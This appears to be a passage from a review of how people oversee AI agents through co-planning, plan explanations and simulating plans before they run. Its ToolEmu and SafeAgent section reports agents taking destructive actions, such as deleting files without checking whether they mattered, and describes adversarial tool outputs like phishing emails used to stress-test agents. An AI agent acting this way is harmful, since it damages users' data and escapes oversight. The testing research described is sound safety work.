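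If a list of "temporary" files to be deleted includes last year's accounts, a developer can spot the mistake without understanding the command. But she can't tell from the list whether another program needs one of the less familiar files. To find out, she or the agent could first try the deletion on a copy.

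## Agreeing on a plan before the agent acts

In co-planning, a person and an agent write or edit a plan together before the agent carries it out. This lets the person see how the steps fit together, which they might never see if they approved each action just before it happened. Co-planning takes more of the person's attention at the start but could save interruptions and corrections later.

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give several reasons to expect that agreeing on a plan first will help. A person who reads a draft plan can see that the agent has misunderstood a vague request while the mistake is still easy to correct. The person may also know a better way to do the task. For example, the agent may plan to look on Amazon for a Microsoft Surface laptop charger, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it can change that step. Someone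 who has agreed to a plan may also not need to watch the agent so closely.

### From a draft to an agreed plan

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft in which several agents browse the web, write code and handle files. The lead agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then drafts a plan as a list of steps in plain English. Each step has a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can rewrite the steps, or comment on them and get a new draft, as often as they like. The agents start work only when the user accepts the plan. If the lead agent later finds that the plan has to change, it drafts a new one and asks for approval again.

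*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for scientists, built into a document editor, that also divides the steps between the person and the agent. A researcher highlights a question in her notes, and the agent proposes a few plans. She picks one and assigns each step to the agent or herself. In the paper's invented example, she gives the agent the laborious, low-risk paper searches and connects the papers' ideas herself. If she rewrites a step and the later ones no longer make sense, the system replaces them.

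When the user runs the plan, the agent works until it reaches a step assigned to her, then waits for her to finish it. She can also run the plan one step at a time and correct each result before the next step uses it.

With such a plan, the traveller in He and Lim's scenario could let the agent list the flights, choose the connection herself, and then let the agent book the hotel. The agent would have to stop before the most important choice. But she would have to recognize from the plan that she should make that choice herself, and a step described as "select a suitable flight" looks routine.

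### When people can change the plan

According to research cited in Zhu and colleagues' review, a clear structure helps people understand a plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether letting people change the plan also improves the results. Their 248 online participants worked through six everyday tasks with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model already old at the time. The agent drafted each plan as a tree, with numbered main steps and more detailed steps beneath them. It then turned each main step into a single action, such as booking a flight, in a simulated environment with no real money.

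About half the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan, while the others had to accept it as it was. About half of each group could also check each action as the agent carried out the plan, and correct it or replace it with their own, which made four groups in all. He and colleagues rated every plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered the whole request in enough detail. The last four columns of the table give the share of correct results by what participants could change.

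| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | Nothing | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make two currency trades | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set weekday alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights there and back | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
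| Plan a week in Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Involving people made little difference to the results. Those who could change both the plan and the actions did best, but only by two percentage points over those who could change nothing. That gap could easily be due to chance. Editing made the plans slightly worse on average.

He and colleagues had also expected people who took part to trust the agent more when it was right and less when it was wrong, but they found no such effect. Participants who could edit the plan found the work more demanding and felt less confident about the plan, but they were no better at telling a good plan from a bad one.

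### A plausible plan that fails

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan had two main steps, one to log in to the bank and one to make both trades. Because the agent took only one action per main step, it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. The remedy was to split the second step in two. A tutorial had explained the one-action rule to the participants.

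None of the people who had to keep the original plan got the right result, yet 80% to 89% of them trusted it to produce one. Their trust is understandable, because the plan is tidy, lists both trades with the right amounts, and includes a line to confirm that each trade succeeded. Someone checking it against the request would find nothing missing.

People look more closely at an obviously bad plan, but a plausible one gives them a reason to stop checking and approve a whole series of actions at once. The questions about assumptions that Ghosh and colleagues tested might help with some plausible plans, but in this case the faulty assumption was about how the agent would read the plan, and the plan did not mention it. Only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan ended up with both trades.

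The trust figures for the other flawed plans are harder to interpret. He et al. counted trust in a plan as justified only if the plan had the top rating, regardless of the outcome. The credit card plan was rated 3, so trusting it counted as a mistake. But the agent working alone still got the right result 78% of the time, so most people who trusted the plan were being reasonable.

### Edits that did harm

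A plan that already has the top rating can only stay the same or get worse when someone edits it. This was clearest in the alarm task, where correct results fell from 95% with the original plan to 75% with the edited ones when the agent carried them out without help.

Participants used the delete button 394 times, about twice as often as the button for adding a step, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. He and colleagues do not report which edits caused the harm, but deletions are a likely cause. The agent took the times, names and account numbers for its actions from the detailed steps, so deleting a line that looked redundant could remove a date the agent needed. The harm may be larger than reported, because the analysis left out four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans.

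Whether editing is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how often the draft is wrong. As in Horvitz's rule for when an agent should act, the expected gain from editing flawed drafts must outweigh the expected loss from editing sound ones. In the groups where the agent acted alone, editing gained 10 percentage points in the currency task and lost 20 in the alarm task. With those figures, editing is worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of drafts are flawed. Two tasks are far too few for a general estimate, but as agents get better at planning, fewer drafts have flaws, and routinely inviting people to edit every plan becomes harder to justify as a way of catching mistakes.

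Real travellers also have reason to edit the plan because they have many preferences, and the agent can't know them all. This experiment could not measure this, since its participants worked from fixed instructions and had no preferences of their own to add.

### How people used the two systems

When 12 people tried Magentic-UI for an hour, they usually edited plans to fit their preferences. Seven changed plans to add something they wanted. Three were disappointed that the agent did not take up their changes, which suggests that people who can edit a plan may have less control than they expect. The system scored about 75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five participants said they would like to use it often. One noticed that the agent was not looking up aquarium prices on the official website, and decided to trust it anyway.

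Feng and colleagues (2026) compared Cocoa with a chat assistant that used the same underlying agent. Sixteen researchers used both on open questions from their own projects. Their median rating for ease of steering was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat assistant. Ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly, though a study this small could easily miss a modest difference.

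Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps in their plans and reassigned 15. Most gave nearly all the steps to the agent, some because they were curious about what it would do. Seven then used Cocoa for a week in their own work and kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading and developing an argument. One often kept the last step, coming up with the new idea, because they did not trust an agent with something nobody had done before.

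These results show that people can use a shared plan to direct an agent, and that they divide the work differently once they know the agent. They do not show that the research improved, because Feng and colleagues did not measure its quality independently. People may have changed steps only because they wanted something different, which may also be why Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. The chat assistant also showed no editable plan, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing a plan from the effects of dividing up its steps or pausing between them.

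### Results from simulated users

The largest reported gains from this kind of collaboration came from an experiment in which a language model, rather than a person, played the user. Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web searches, calculations and reading files. The simulated user commented on plans, helped when the agent got stuck, and gave an answer if the agent had none.

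| Who helped the agent | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 30.3% |
| A simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% |
| A simulated user with the agent's own model, plus notes on the task | 51.9% |

The notes included a human-written plan for solving the question. The last row therefore shows how much an agent gains from someone who already knows how to do the task. Some of that gain did not come from planning, because the simulated user supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions.

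Mozannar and colleagues call these figures a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can offer any kind of help at any time. That would be right if interventions always helped, but participants in the study by He and colleagues made sound plans worse. For users who do not know how to do the task, the figures could just as well be too high.

### Two pictures of one task

One Magentic-UI participant said they were lenient about the plans because they did not know exactly how the system worked. More generally, the agent bases its plan on its own picture of the task, meaning the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires and does. The person judges the plan by a different picture, so they can mistake a sound plan for a bad one or the reverse. In the flight example, the cheap ticket is a good choice according to the agent's picture, which does not include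 the wedding.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose that an agent explain a plan by correcting the person's mental model of the task. In their example, a robot has to carry a block to another place and may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its body before it moves. So it plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm (which also lowers its body), move, and put the block down. A person who does not know that the robot may topple will think tucking in the arm is a wasted step.

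They define the cost of a plan in a given model as the total cost of its actions, or as infinite if the plan would not reach the goal in that model. A plan needs explaining when it has the lowest possible cost in the agent's model but not in the person's. The explanation is then the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that makes

cost of the plan in the corrected model = lowest possible cost in the corrected model.

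The robot's model contains three facts that the person's lacks: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered body, and tucking in the arm lowers the body. The robot needs to mention only the first, because once the person knows that moving requires a tucked arm, no shorter plan works in their model either. If it mentioned only the second, the person would expect the robot to crouch, and tucking in the arm would still look like a mistake.

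To find the smallest explanation, the agent starts from the person's model and tries corrections until its plan is the best one under the corrected model. Twenty differences between the person's model and the agent's would give more than a million possible sets of corrections, so the algorithm first tries those that concern actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the person would expect.

A short explanation can also fail later, when the person learns something new. Suppose an agent plans a flight for a traveller who expected to take the train, and tells her that the train is not running. She accepts the flight. Then she finds a cheap coach and concludes that the agent made a mistake, because it never mentioned that the coach arrives too late. Chakraborti and colleagues define a stricter kind of explanation that no remaining difference between the person's knowledge and the agent's can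 undo. In this case, it would include the coach's arrival time. Such an explanation is longer, but probably better for an assistant that someone uses every week.

### Do people explain plans this way?

In a second paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked people to play a robot in a collapsed building. Each person had to justify 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking changes on that map. The 12 people with no limit on length mostly marked every difference between the two maps. Another 10, who were asked to use as little information as possible, mostly marked only the differences needed to show that the route was the best one.

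People can produce short explanations, but they don't seem to prefer them unless they have a reason to be brief. The maps had few differences, so it was easy to list them all. Many participants also added comments in their own words, and they were more sure that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) summarises map-based studies in which people who received such explanations understood them and considered them necessary. There is often more than one smallest explanation, though, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value some of these more than others.

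The method also requires a model of what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the agent already has this model, though they acknowledge that in practice the agent would have to learn it. They also assume that a person with the right facts can work out the best plan as well as the agent can, which is doubtful for a trip with a dozen linked bookings.

Recent work tries to do without a full model of the person. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that robots helping people in daily life have such a model, and uses a language model to predict from a person's question what they have misunderstood. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues let people question a plan in ordinary language and use language-model agents to explain which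 of the people's goals conflict. A traveller who asks "why not the later flight?" reveals a good deal about what she believes without having to describe her whole picture of the trip.

### Correcting the agent instead

Model reconciliation brings the person's understanding of the task closer to the agent's, which helps only if the agent's understanding is right. If the agent doesn't know about the wedding, for example, the traveller would be right to object to its plan even after it told her everything it knew about fares. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2023), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, therefore distinguish the true task from the person's and the agent's understanding of it, and describe corrections in both directions.

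A person can correct the agent by editing its plan, but the agent then learns what to do without learning why. If the traveller only replaces the flight, the agent may still book a hotel on the wrong side of the city, whereas if she tells it about the wedding, it can correct both. A plan editor could prompt the user for the reason behind a change and then check the remaining steps against it.

### What a plan leaves out

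Even when the person and the agent agree on a plan, it describes only what the agent intends to do. In He and colleagues' experiment, the agent carried out 717 plans with the top rating, and 235 of them still ended in a wrong result. Nearly all the failures came from wrong details in an action or from invalid actions.

The plan for the trip to Japan was correct. The agent would show the user several itineraries and ask them to choose one. When it worked alone, the agent chose one itself, usually a route that did not match the request, and then booked hotels to go with it. About 80% of the participants trusted the plan, and their trust was justified by the experiment's measure, even though the agent working alone got the trip right only 6% of the time. Even people who could correct each action mostly missed the error.

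A current model would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but some failures have nothing to do with the agent's competence. A step that says "take the 9:00 flight and change planes within an hour" reads the same whether that flight runs late 3% of the time or 30%. One participant suggested working in rounds of planning, testing and observing before settling on a plan. He et al. similarly propose that the agent simulate its plan first, so that people can see the outcome before deciding whether to change anything.

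## How a plan is simulated before it is carried out

The traveller or her agent could look up how often a flight runs late. Working out how a delay would affect the rest of the trip is harder, because the effect depends on later flights, hotel check-in times and everything else in the plan. They can find out by simulating the whole plan many times in a model of the world.

### From one plan to many outcomes

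The procedure needs a plan, a starting state (such as today's bookings, fares and account balance), a simulator and a number of rollouts, *n*.

1. Set the simulator to the starting state.
2. Carry out the next step of the plan in the simulator, and treat the result as the new state.
3. Repeat step 2 until the plan ends or cannot continue.
4. Record the outcome, the total cost and any constraint that the plan broke, such as a budget or a deadline.
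5. Go back to step 1 until there are *n* rollouts.
6. Return all the results: how often each outcome occurred, how much the costs varied, and how often the plan broke each constraint.

The last step asks for all the results because a single score can hide what the traveller cares about. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cheap flight can turn out in three ways:

| What happens | Chance | Extra cost | The wedding that evening |
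| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She makes the connection | 70% | $0 | She arrives in time |
| She misses it and flies later that day | 25% | $100 | She arrives in time |
| She misses it and stays overnight | 5% | $500 | She misses it |

The average extra cost is 0.25 × $100 + 0.05 × $500 = $50, the same amount the later flight would add to the fare. A score based on average cost would therefore rank the two flights equally, but the full results also show a 1 in 20 chance of missing the wedding. The agent can count that as a broken constraint only if she has told it about the wedding, though seeing a list of arrival times might remind her to mention it.

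### How many rollouts are enough

If *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the values of the individual rollouts, the estimate of the plan's expected value is their average:

(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*.

Another set of rollouts would give a slightly different average. The standard error measures the typical size of this sampling error, and is approximately

*s* / √*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the values. For the cheap flight, *s* is about $112, so the standard error is about $22 after 25 rollouts, $11 after 100 and $6 after 400. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. If the later flight cost only $30 more, 100 rollouts would leave some doubt about which was cheaper on average, but 400 would probably settle it.

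Rare failures need more rollouts. If a failure occurs with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent rollouts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a plan fails in a particular way 1% of the time, it takes 299 simulated runs, or rollouts, to have a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once. It takes 29 rollouts for a failure that occurs 10% of the time, and nearly 3,000 for one that occurs 0.1% of the time. An agent that simulates a plan 20 times has an 18% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time.

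Measuring how common a failure is takes more simulated runs than finding it once. Estimating a 1% failure rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 runs. Even if 300 runs show no failures, the true rate could still be close to 1%. That risk may be acceptable when the failure is a late hotel check-in, but not when it is deleting a company's only copy of its accounts.

These formulas cover only the error from running too few rollouts. If the simulator leaves out airline strikes, running more rollouts will not add them.

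### What can serve as a simulator

| Simulator | What it gets right | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test copy of the real system | How the software actually behaves | Anything outside the copy, such as a bank or a customer | Making and resetting copies |
| Engineering or statistical model | Physical laws, or frequencies in past records | Factors its builders left out, and conditions unlike those in the records | Building and checking the model |
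| Language model predicting the next state | The usual responses of many kinds of software | Exact facts and hidden details | At least one model call per step |
| Language models playing the people affected | Plausible questions, objections and misunderstandings | How many real people would react in each way | Many model calls, and checks against real people |

When an agent proposes deleting supposedly temporary files, a developer can first delete them in a test copy of the system to see whether other programs still run without them. Some commands also offer a dry run, which lists what they would do without doing it.

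Copying an agent's workspace used to be slow. Saving and restarting a Docker container, a common kind of isolated workspace, can take ten seconds, according to *DeltaBox* (2026). At that speed, saving and restarting would add 50 minutes to 300 rollouts run one after another. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), agents with slow resets either explore fewer alternatives or use a lot of time and memory. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang, 2026) describes a file system that stores only what each copy changes. It creates a copy in under 350 microseconds, however large the original is, so 300 copies would take about a tenth of a second. The agent can try several solutions in parallel, keep the one that works and discard the rest.

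The copy has to include everything the action affects. *DeltaBox* explains that if an agent restores a project's files but not the memory of a running program, the program will still hold file contents that no longer exist. *Planarian* (2026) presents a system whose snapshots also cover remote services that the agent has changed. But restoring a snapshot cannot unsend an email that a client has already read.

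Even ordinary desktop software can be awkward to experiment with. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, note that Microsoft Office programs behave predictably but are slow to operate and can undo only some actions, and that one mistake may damage a document. They therefore trained a model that first describes in words what an action would change and then draws the next screen. *MobileDreamer* (2026) observes that predicting the next screen as text takes little computation but loses the positions of buttons, while predicting it as an image takes a lot of computation and gets fine details wrong.

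In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a language model on more than 10 million recorded interactions to imitate seven kinds of environment, including command lines, phone apps and web search. Given the history so far and a new action, the model predicts what the environment would return. Its predictions, which scored 58.7 out of 100 on the team's own benchmark, are much less accurate than a test copy of the environment, but the model can imitate systems that nobody could copy or safely experiment on.

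The model also follows instructions about what should go wrong. In one example, it is told that a computer has 2 GB of free disk space and must show an installation that downloads normally, then fails for lack of room. A traveller's agent could similarly ask for a late first flight and see what happens to the rest of the trip, instead of repeating the simulation until a delay occurs. This would show whether the plan can cope with a delay, but not how likely a delay is. A statistical model based on the airline's records would be far better for estimating that.

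Having a language model play people is useful when a plan's result depends on how people respond. For example, an agent that has drafted a letter about a rent increase could have a model play several tenants to see which paragraph they misread. Tests of Magentic-UI used a model to play the system's user.

An agent can combine these methods. He and Lim suggest that the level of detail should depend on how critical the task is, since running code is slow but informative, while a language model's sketch is quick but may leave out something important. An agent could sensibly sketch a dozen plans with a language model, then run the best two in a test copy.

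### Searching through possible actions

An agent can also use a simulator to find a plan. The possible plans form a tree that branches at every step. Five options at each of five steps give 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, so the agent needs a way to score unfinished sequences and focus on the promising ones.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) gave web agents a way to try out different actions before committing to a sequence. The agent actually performed these actions, on test copies of a shopping site, a forum and other websites. It repeatedly picked the most promising page it had reached so far, had a language model score that page, and tried up to five further actions from it. The score was the average of 20 separate judgements, each of which was 1 for a finished task, 0.5 for a page on the way to success or 0 for a failure. To return to an earlier page,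 the agent reset the site and repeated the actions that led there. After examining up to 20 pages, it committed to the best sequence it had found.

The search raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images. On WebArena, an older benchmark with 812 tasks, the rate rose from 15.0% to 19.2%.

The quality of the scoring made a large difference. On a subset of 200 tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search, 28.5% with search and one judgement per page, and 37.0% with 20 judgements. When the benchmark's own record of success replaced the model's judgements, the agent reached 43.5%.

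This kind of search can require up to 20 times as many model calls. It is also unsafe on a live shopping site, where trying an action may mean placing an order. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, therefore had a language model imagine the results instead. Their system, WebDreamer, proposes several actions, drops the irrelevant ones, and writes a short description of what each remaining action would change. A language model scores these descriptions, and the agent takes the action *a* with the highest value of

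score(simulate(current page, *a*)).

It then looks at the real page that results and starts again.

| | No look-ahead | WebDreamer | Tree search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VisualWebArena (233 tasks on test copies) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks on live sites) | 26.0% | 37.0% | – |
| Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks on live sites) | 20.2% | 25.0% | – |
| Average time for a shopping task | 88 seconds | 179 seconds | 786 seconds |

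WebDreamer got most of the benefit of tree search in under a quarter of the time. The samples are small (the gain on Mind2Web-Live is five tasks), but WebDreamer showed gains on all three benchmarks. To test whether the imagined results mattered, Gu and colleagues also had the model score each action directly. This helped only a little, which suggests that most of the gain came from the simulation.

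WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. With two or three steps, the model tended to generate useful next actions that were not available on the predicted page, so every option looked good. However, an agent that looks one step ahead can predict that clicking "Buy" on a ticket leads to a confirmation page, but not that the ticket will make its user miss a wedding.

### Stronger agents, smaller gains

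Both experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and their agents failed most of the tasks. Later research has examined whether look-ahead still helps more capable agents, and which part of it helps.

*Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an agent to choose among its own proposed actions on 116 Android phone tasks. In the first, a learned world model predicted the next screen for each action, and a language model judged the predictions. In the second, a ranking model trained on recorded examples of correct actions chose without simulation.

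| Model behind the agent | Agent's first choice | With look-ahead | With the trained ranker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.1% | 25.3% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9% | 27.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.8% | 42.2% | 46.6% |

Look-ahead improved the weakest agent's results by seven points and the strongest agent's by little more than one. The comparison with the ranker is not quite fair, because the ranker had special training and the judge of the predicted screens did not. The researchers therefore trained a second ranker that also received the predicted screens. It distinguished correct actions from incorrect ones practically as well as the first.

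They call this difference the *decision value* of a world model, meaning how much its predictions improve the choices, given an equally well-trained judge. They found almost no decision value in one-step predictions of phone screens. On a set of simple web tasks, however, look-ahead scored 38.9% with the smaller Qwen model, compared with 32.0% for the ranker. With the larger model, look-ahead did slightly worse than the model's own first choices.

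Inaccurate predictions could explain why simulating actions first gives agents such small gains. To test this, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent perfect predictions in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*. They saved the state of a virtual computer, tried each proposed action, took a screenshot of the result and restored the computer. On 360 desktop tasks, the agent succeeded 47.4% of the time without look-ahead and about as often with WebDreamer's method. True screenshots from two steps ahead raised the success rate to 50.6%. A tutorial for the task alone raised it to 57.4%, and adding the true screenshots made almost no difference.

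When the agent failed despite seeing the real future, the most common reason was that it misjudged whether it had finished the task. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that agents need to get better at judging futures, and that more accurate predictions alone may not help much.

An earlier experiment supports this. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the option of trying out actions in an exact copy of a game or robot task. Average success fell by four to eight percentage points for six of the models, and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Requiring the models to simulate before acting made the results even worse. The models often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress.

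GPT-5's largest gain, from 77% to 89% success, came in a game where one wrong step can drop the player through the ice. This is one result among many, but it fits the idea that looking ahead helps most when a mistake is final and easy to recognise.

Simulation may have mattered so much more in the WebDreamer experiment because GPT-4o needed the result of a click spelled out before it could judge the click, while newer or specially trained models can predict the result from the button. If so, a simulator is mainly useful when it supplies information that the agent lacks. For example, an agent that can guess what a "Book" button does still cannot work out from the button that the flight runs late 30% of the time.

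These benchmarks are also a poor test of simulation as a safeguard. They count finished tasks, so an agent that avoided one disastrous purchase in 300 would score hardly any better. None of the experiments used the strongest current models as agents, and those models may be better at judging simulated outcomes.

World models have produced clearer gains when used to train agents. The Qwen Team trained an agent in about 4,000 simulated environments, which raised its scores on two tests of everyday computer work from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. On a web-research test, an agent trained with a simulated search engine scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for an agent trained with a real one. The simulated engine could be set to make answers harder to find. A wrong prediction also does less harm in training, because it doesn't lead to a real action such as booking a flight.

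### Imitating tools to find dangerous behaviour

Developers can also use a simulator to test the agent itself. In ToolEmu, a system that Ruan and colleagues presented in 2023, a language model imitates the agent's tools. When the agent calls a tool to transfer money or delete a folder, the model writes a plausible response, so developers do not have to build each tool or put a real account at risk. Another language model then checks the record for risky actions.

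The system came with 144 test cases, involving 311 tools and risks such as financial loss and breaches of privacy. Ruan and colleagues had reviewers check the failures it found, and the reviewers judged that 68.8% could really happen. That is accurate enough to give developers a list of problems to investigate, but with nearly a third of the reported failures false, the results are unreliable for estimating how often an agent fails.

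Dangerous situations may be too rare to appear in ordinary rollouts. *SafeAgent* (2025) therefore adds an adversarial mode, in which the model simulating the tools is given a risk and produces outputs meant to cause it, such as an email with a phishing link. A few runs can then expose a weakness that might otherwise take thousands to find, but the share of these runs that go wrong does not measure how often the failure would happen in normal use.

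Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, used ToolEmu to study why agents take risky actions. They collected 328 simulated runs in which an agent had done something dangerous, such as deleting files to free up disk space without checking whether they mattered. Language models recognised the danger more than 98% of the time when given a general description of the situation, and 60% to 88% of the time when shown the detailed record. The models acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases when placed in the same situation just before the mistake.

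The last figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were overall, because the researchers chose situations where agents had already gone wrong. The models also date from early 2025 or before. But the gap between knowing about a risk and avoiding it is large, and it was not consistently smaller in the more capable models studied.

A separate check raised the share of safe behaviour considerably, to between 45% and 80%. The researchers had the same language model restate the situation in general terms, review each proposed action, and send risky ones back to the agent. An agent that simulates its own plans could use the same arrangement when it records broken constraints. If the agent that wrote the plan is the only judge of its rollouts, it may simulate deleting the wrong files and still count the run as a success.

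## Showing simulated consequences to the person who decides

A second model can check simulated runs for dangerous actions, but it can't determine how much missing a wedding would matter to the traveller. She has to weigh that against the fare herself, so she needs to see the possible outcomes before she approves the booking.

### Several futures instead of one proposal

He and Lim propose simulation-in-the-loop, in which the traveller would compare several simulated futures before she answers. The futures are meant to help her understand the choice, so they should include some that the agent would not recommend. He and Lim distinguish this from planning, which looks for the best path. They expect people who compare futures to discover limits and preferences that they would not have thought to state at the start.

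A designer has to make three choices, which He and Lim call lookahead depth, exploration breadth and granularity.

The first is how far ahead to simulate. A forecast that stops when the plane lands shows the delay but not its effect on the hotel or the wedding. A forecast of the whole trip would include those effects, but errors build up and she has more to read.

The second is how many futures to show. If she sees only one, she may never think of the alternatives, but a dozen could overwhelm her. The futures also have to differ in ways that matter, since four flights that leave within the same hour wouldn't give her much of a choice.

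The third is how much detail to include. A quick sketch might have her "take the next flight" after a missed connection but omit that the last flight leaves at 8 p.m.

These choices affect each other. If the trip involves three more decisions with four options each, there are 64 possible itineraries, before counting any delays. An agent that looks further ahead therefore has to leave out a larger share of what it finds.

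Since He and Lim ran no experiment, the evidence for their proposal has to come from studies of its parts and of similar systems.

### When the safer flight is worth $50

Suppose that any delay would make the traveller miss her connection. Let *p* be the probability of a delay and *L* the amount she would lose by missing the connection, including the trouble it would cause her. The later flight is worth the extra $50 when

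*p* × *L* > $50, or equivalently *L* > $50 / *p*.

With the 30% risk in He and Lim's example, the later flight is worth it if missing the connection would cost her more than about $167. If the true risk is only 10%, missing it would have to cost her more than $500. In the simulated trip, a missed connection cost $100 five times out of six and $500 otherwise, an average of about $167, so the two flights came out equal when the wedding was ignored.

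She only needs to know whether a missed connection would cost her more or less than the threshold, not the exact amount. If she has nothing planned that evening and would lose about $80, the cheap flight is better at either level of risk. If she would pay $2,000 to avoid missing the connection, the later flight is better whenever the risk is above 2.5%. The exact risk matters most when her loss is between $167 and $500. At $300, for example, the cheap flight has an expected loss of $90 at a 30% risk and $30 at a 10% risk.

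An agent could therefore show the threshold next to the risk and ask whether missing the connection would cost her more than that amount. It should also give the probability of a missed connection, which is not the same as the probability of a delay. If only half of the delays are long enough to make her miss the connection, the risk of missing it falls to 15% and the threshold rises to about $333. If the agent shows only "30% delay risk", she has to work this out herself.

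### Displays that people can count

A correct probability helps only if people can use it. *When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced the quantile dotplot, a display for small screens that divides the predicted outcomes into equally likely parts and draws one dot for each, so people can estimate a probability by counting. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance. For the cheap flight, 14 dots would show the traveller making her connection, five would show her arriving later that day, and one the next morning.

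People's probability estimates varied about 1.15 times less with these dotplots than with density plots, which show probability as the area under a curve. This modest improvement in reading a forecast does not show that people make better decisions with dotplots.

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) analysed the choices of 408 people, who each had 40 chances to decide when to leave for a bus. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins for every minute they stayed at home watching television and 14 for every minute at brunch with friends, but lost 14 for every minute at the bus stop. The coins counted towards a cash bonus. After each decision, participants learned when the bus had come and what they had earned.

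Fernandes and colleagues scored each choice by its average payoff over all possible arrival times, so a lucky guess did not count as a good decision. By the last trial, people who saw 50 dots reached 97% of the best possible payoff, five percentage points more than people who saw only the most likely arrival time. Their choices were also more consistent. A cumulative plot, which showed the chance of still catching the bus at each minute, worked nearly as well.

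Each text display stated a time and the chance that the bus would come then or later, and the results depended on which chance it gave. People did nearly as well as with the best plots when the chance was 60% or 99%, but hardly better than with no information about uncertainty when it was 85%. A single figure can be correct but not be the one the decision depends on, and the same could be true of a note about delay risk.

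These gains also took practice. Decisions with the best displays improved by about five percentage points over the course of the experiment, and participants saw the result of each decision. A traveller who books a few flights a year gets much less feedback. The bus forecasts were also accurate because the experimenters drew the arrival times from the distributions they displayed, whereas an agent's forecast may be wrong.

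### Rehearsing the agent's work

People can also watch a simulated job from start to finish and correct the agent along the way. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets them do this for organising university seminars by email. One agent plans the work and drafts the messages. Language models play the invited speakers, based on short descriptions, such as one of a famous professor who often does not reply. A simulated day takes a minute or two, and no real emails go out.

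The user reviews the agent's plans, actions and drafts, and the system turns the user's corrections into written policies and email templates. It also records when the agent should stop and ask. In one example, a simulated speaker asks to give her talk over Zoom. No policy covers this, so the agent asks the organiser, who allows it, and the system saves the answer as a rule. The organiser has settled the question before a real speaker raises it, which is the kind of discovery He and Lim hope for.

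Ten people used the system on two consecutive days, each time to fill four dates with four speakers. On a seven-point scale, their reported reliance on it rose from 4.90 after the first session to 5.75 after the second. Comfort with letting the AI do the planning rose from about 5 before the first session to about 6.5 after the second. Participants remained more cautious about letting it send emails without their approval. Their comfort with this rose from about 3 to 4.3, but hardly changed for emails asking a speaker to clarify something.

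These figures show how much people said they relied on the agent, not how often they followed or checked it. All ten people already used generative AI every day, and no comparison group used the system without rehearsing, so the increase could come from familiarity with the software.

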